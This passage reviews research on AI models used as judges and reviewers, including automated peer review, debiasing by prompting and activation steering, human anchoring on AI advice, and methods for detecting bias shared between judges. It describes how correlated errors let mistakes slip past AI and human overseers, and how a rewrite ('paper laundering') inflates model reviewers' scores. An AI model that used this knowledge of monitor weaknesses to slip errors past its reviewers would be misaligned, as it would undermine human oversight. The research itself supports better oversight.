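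Pairing judges from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. With one type of classifier, the share fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, although the correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another type, the share rose slightly. Two judges with high error rates will often be wrong together even if their errors are independent, so a more accurate judge can be a better choice than a more different one.

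### The dispute over automated peer review

Scientific conferences have to choose between human and model reviewers on a large scale. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received 19,814 papers for its 2026 meeting, and detection software classified 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 of these papers. Human reviewers had given an average of 3.4 out of 10 to the clear rejections and 6.8 to the clear acceptances. The models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2 when they read only the text. These scores barely distinguished good papers from bad ones, so raising a conference's pass mark to correct for their generosity would do little to help.

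Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as an abstract and a results section that reported different speed-ups. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors, or 22.2 percent when told to cross-check the paper's claims. They never caught a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy fell where the tables showed it rising. Pixtral-Large, the better of the two at finding errors, also proposed the errors and judged which reviews found them. A person who rechecked 63 of its verdicts agreed with 92 percent of them. Both models are old, so newer ones may do better.

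The authors' reputation, which is known to sway human reviewers, made no difference to the models. Qwen's average score was 7.43 with the authors' names removed, 7.44 with highly ranked universities attached and 7.38 with invented minor ones. Pixtral's scores were just as steady. People who favour automation can cite this result and the inconsistency of human reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) opposes automated reviews but acknowledges that, in experiments at another conference, other reviewers would have reached a different decision on about half of the accepted papers.

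They reply that human reviewers have different expertise, so their errors partly cancel out, whereas models trained on similar data share errors that averaging can't remove. On 60 papers, model reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with people's, though the 0.15 is partly due to noise in the human scores. Better evidence comes from what Baumann and colleagues call paper laundering, in which a model rewrites a paper without any new experiments. This cost about 25 cents a paper and raised three model reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. Some of that increase may be deserved because the writing was clearer, but many of the changes only added words of caution or emphasis. With human reviewers, an author can't count on a trick that works on one also working on the next.

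Whether shared errors make models worse reviewers than people overall depends on how large those errors are. Suppose three people review a paper, with a shared bias of 0.5 points and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Averaging their scores gives a mean squared error of 0.5² + 1.5²/3 = 1. Model reviewers with almost no noise would be more accurate than these people if the models' shared bias were below one point, and less accurate if it were above.

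The human reviewers' shared bias could also be larger than this. If all three give a paper an extra point because its author is famous, averaging won't remove that bias either, and the models would do better with any bias below about 1.3 points. Kohli's data seem to show that people are more independent, since panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people share would never count as an error.

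Baumann and colleagues point out that there is no agreed correct rating of a paper's quality, so nobody can simply measure whether human or AI reviewers are less biased. At the AAAI conference in 2026, which provided AI reviews alongside human ones, survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

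## Whether the biases can be reduced, and at what cost

If a model shares human biases, its developer could keep them, because human reviewers know what to look for, or remove them, so that the model and its reviewers make fewer of the same mistakes. Schneier and Sanders propose training models to make the kinds of mistakes people make, but nobody appears to have done this with a general-purpose language model, so almost all the evidence comes from attempts to remove bias.

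### Warning the model

The simplest method is to tell the model about the bias. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, surveyed earlier methods and found that they either worked on only some biases or needed long prompts and answers. Shuffling the options, for example, helps only when the model favors a position in the list. They then tested two short instructions borrowed from research on crowdsourced workers. In one, they named the bias and asked the model to be aware of it. In the other, they asked it to answer as most people would.

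In one test, GPT-3.5 was asked to choose the better of two answers after being told which one most people preferred. On 52 percent of pairs, it chose whichever answer the majority was said to prefer. Naming the bias in the prompt cut this to 26 percent, while asking for most people's answer raised it to more than 95 percent. Naming the bias also helped GPT-4, from 21 to 14 percent. But it did not reduce GPT-4's sensitivity to the order of the answers, which made its choices inconsistent on about 15 percent of pairs. This method also requires the user to know which bias to name.

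Later tests are less encouraging. In a test of only one model on one task, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning made a judge less sensitive to an earlier score. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues tested warnings on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The warnings greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option in opinion questions, but accuracy on biases of judgement such as anchoring fell by 4.4 percentage points. "Accuracy" here means giving the same answer as on a control prompt, so a warning that changed the model's answers for some other reason could also have lowered it. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on framing questions but fell from 43 to 22 percent on questions about hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for immediate rewards.

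### Changing the model's internal activity

Huang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which alters the numbers a model computes internally as it works. They gave Llama and Qwen pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged relying on a mental shortcut. The average difference in internal activity between the two gave them a direction, v. When the model answered new questions, they shifted its activity h at one layer away from that direction:

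h′ = h − αv

Here α is the strength of the shift. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26 to 32 percent.

Reducing the biases lowers general ability more than the paper's abstract suggests. It reports these reductions alongside "negligible degradation" for Llama on 25 tests of general ability. But Llama was tested at a strength of 0.1, which reduced its bias by only 5 to 9 percent, and the large reductions required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. At a strength of 2.2 for judgement biases, Qwen's bias fell by about 14 percent and its average test score fell by 19 points.

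Random directions also worked about as well as the learned ones. For Llama's judgement biases, the learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.121 and random directions by 0.111. Random directions did slightly better in three of the eight combinations of model and type of bias, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant. Much of the improvement may come from disrupting the model in general. That would be bad for oversight, because a disrupted model makes more errors and reviewers can't learn where to look for them.

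### Asking for several estimates

People can often improve an estimate by making a second guess and averaging the two. Jhang tested a similar method on models, asking for five estimates with weights that add up to 1 and taking the weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 read about a keen birdwatcher and estimated the chance that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its single estimate was 2 percent. In a separate call, it gave five estimates of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for an average of 1.925 percent. But guesses written in one reply are likely to share any bias, and averaging won't remove it.

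Asking for five estimates helped some models and harmed others. Jhang told models how a story had ended and then asked how likely that ending was, so the right answer was 100 percent. On this task, the five-estimate format reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error by 4.2 points but increased gpt-oss-120b's by 10.7. Of the results from Jhang's 45 planned tests, only this increase clearly exceeded the size Jhang had set in advance as meaningful. The format also made gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.8 Flash less responsive to advice from an informed adviser, which they should have used. A method that makes a model less responsive to irrelevant details can also make it less responsive to relevant ones.

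A follow-up experiment suggests that asking for weights causes most of the added error. The request increased three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 points, while using those weights instead of a plain average changed them by less than 0.1. The order in which estimates are requested may also matter. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 points with a single estimate and 19.3 with five. It fell to 7.3 when the model had to commit to one best estimate before listing the five.

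### More time for doubtful cases

Overseers can also try to reduce the reviewer's bias. Rastogi and colleagues, in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), model anchoring on an AI's answer as giving that answer too much weight. If two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, the reviewer's belief in outcome y is proportional to

P(evidence | y) × P(AI's answer | y)^β

where β is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule and greater than 1 for someone who anchors. Suppose a reviewer's own evidence favours "fail" by 3 to 1, and the AI's answer favours "pass" by 2 to 1. With β at 1, "fail" wins by 3 to 2. With β at 2, the AI's ratio becomes 4 to 1 and "pass" wins by 4 to 3.

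Rastogi and colleagues expected people to move further from the anchor if they had more time. They trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, then showed them an AI's predictions. For eight students, the researchers replaced a correct prediction with the wrong one. People rejected these wrong predictions 48 percent of the time with 10 seconds per student and 67 percent with 25.

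Reviewers can't spend longer on everything, so a second experiment, with 479 people, tested giving reviewers 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Their overall accuracy was 61.0 percent, no better than the 61.5 percent scored by people who had the same time for every case. Telling people whether the AI's confidence was low or high helped more. On low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong, people told the confidence level were right 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent in the other groups that saw the AI's predictions, but people who never saw the predictions were right 61.8 percent of the time. The extra time and the confidence label together recovered less than a third of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the AI's answer, and it's unclear from this experiment how much of that came from the label.

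Later work also suggests that choosing the doubtful cases is easier than reviewing them well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's top two answers helped on the questions it got right but made no meaningful difference on those it got wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists gave an AI's advice about half the weight in their final estimates, and that time pressure strengthened their anchoring on the advice.

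### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Evidence on ordinary anchors supports the earlier advice to write down an answer before seeing the model's. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people were still anchored by a number they saw after the background information, but less than people who saw it before. Their estimates were about a third of the way from the true value to the number, compared with about halfway for those who saw the number first.

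Attempts to reduce bias have had mixed results in tests with AI advice. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), in one-off decisions, methods such as making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, but three interventions of this kind failed among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such methods made automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective methods frustrating. Reviewers can also anchor on their own first answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two earlier studies in which people under time pressure tended to stay with whichever came first, the AI's recommendation or their own decision.

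Having people make their own judgment before they see an AI's advice seems to work better when the AI's confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is right. In *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), people made a prediction and then saw the advice of an AI that was right 66 percent of the time. Their final accuracy was 67 percent when the AI's confidence was the least reliable guide and 78 percent when it was the most reliable.

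Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure that keeps the judgements separate throughout. A person and an AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. In a simulation using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets, the procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

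| | Share of all cases | Final answer right with AI advice | Final answer right with a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, which protected them from the AI's errors but meant they ignored much of its good advice. The second person did better overall because the AI was usually right, but they corrected far fewer of its errors. Because the 47 percent figure is close to chance, it could reflect either hard cases or a bias shared with the AI.

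By these figures, for every hundred cases overall, the second person gains about 7.8 right answers where the AI is right and loses about 4.3 where it is wrong. If missing an AI error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct AI answer, the advice method is better. The most accurate procedure is therefore not always best for an overseer whose main job is to catch serious errors.

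### Tracking whether agreement reflects a shared bias

An overseer who can't remove a shared bias can at least avoid treating agreement among judges as proof. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking labels, such as a verdict that one answer is better than another. The method jointly estimates the probability that the label is right and the probability that a shared bias is affecting the judges. After each judgement, it decides whether to accept the label, ask another judge, get a new label or send the case for a final decision.

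Suppose a label has a 60 percent chance of being right, and there is a separate 30 percent chance that a bias is pushing judges toward it. Perhaps the label favours the longer of two answers. Without the bias, a judge approves a right label 80 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent. Suppose the bias is strong enough to raise approval of a wrong label to 80 percent. In Yang and colleagues' formula, it then also raises approval of a right label to 98.5 percent. Bayes' rule gives the following result after one approval:

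| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of approval | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, no bias | 42% | 80% | 50.5% |
| Right label, bias | 18% | 98.5% | 26.6% |
| Wrong label, no bias | 28% | 20% | 8.4% |
| Wrong label, bias | 12% | 80% | 14.4% |

The label now has a 77 percent chance of being right. Someone who ignored the possibility of bias would say 86 percent. If eight of ten judges approve, that person would be 99.98 percent sure, but accounting for possible bias gives only 78 percent. Using ten judges instead of one adds almost nothing, because a right label without bias and a wrong label with bias produce the same pattern of approvals.

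A judge unaffected by the bias can help determine whether the label is right. If such a judge is right 90 percent of the time and rejects the label, the probability that the label is right falls from 78 to 28 percent. A person who ignored the bias would still be 99.9 percent sure of the label and would probably dismiss the only useful objection.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 40 factual claims, giving the models background information that was sometimes misleading. A different model did the final check, using evidence it looked up itself and without seeing that information. The method made no errors, while a version that ignored shared bias made one. But a fixed order of checks, chosen in advance using the same calculation, did equally well at the same cost. In another dataset, later judgements supported wrong labels 68.5 percent of the time and right labels 68.8 percent of the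 time, so asking more judges barely helped distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

The method depends on knowing which biases to expect, which way each would push a judgement and how strongly. Familiar biases are easier to specify, which gives some support to people who prefer models with human-like errors. But an overseer still needs a judge that doesn't share the bias to settle doubtful cases.

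### Familiar errors or independent ones

Removing a human-like bias should reduce the overlap between the model's errors and the reviewer's, but it also makes the remaining errors harder for the reviewer to find. The earlier example of files with misleading numbers shows how these effects might balance. The model makes 140 errors in 1,000 files, 60 of them in the 200 files that contain such a number. The reviewer has time to check 200 files.

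If the reviewer checks the files with misleading numbers and recognises 47 percent of the errors there, as at a phi of 0.41, they catch 28 errors and miss 112. If the developer removes the anchoring, the model errs on 10 percent of all files. The reviewer then has no reason to choose one file over another, and a random 200 will contain about 20 of the 100 errors. If the model's errors are now independent of the reviewer's, the reviewer recognises 80 percent of those 20, catching 16 and missing 84 overall. Fewer errors get through, even though the reviewer catches fewer. This would hold even if recognition stayed at 47 percent, when about 91 would get through.

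This favours removing the bias, provided that the method adds no more than about 33 scattered errors per 1,000 files, or 3.3 percentage points. Beyond that, more errors would get through than before. Steering Qwen against judgement biases lowered its scores on the general tests by far more than 3.3 points, though those tests don't measure how many errors it would add on files like these. Similarly, training toward familiar errors helps only if the new errors replace stranger ones that reviewers would have missed, rather than adding to the total.

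No published study appears to have measured this trade-off. Huang and colleagues leave the interaction between models' biases and people's to future work, and Jhang's tests of several estimates did not include human reviewers. Byun and Wilder came closest on the model side when they prompted a model to make different errors and combined its forecasts with people's, but they didn't ask people to find the errors. A direct test would remove a bias from a model and compare how many errors reviewers with limited time miss in its work before and after the change.
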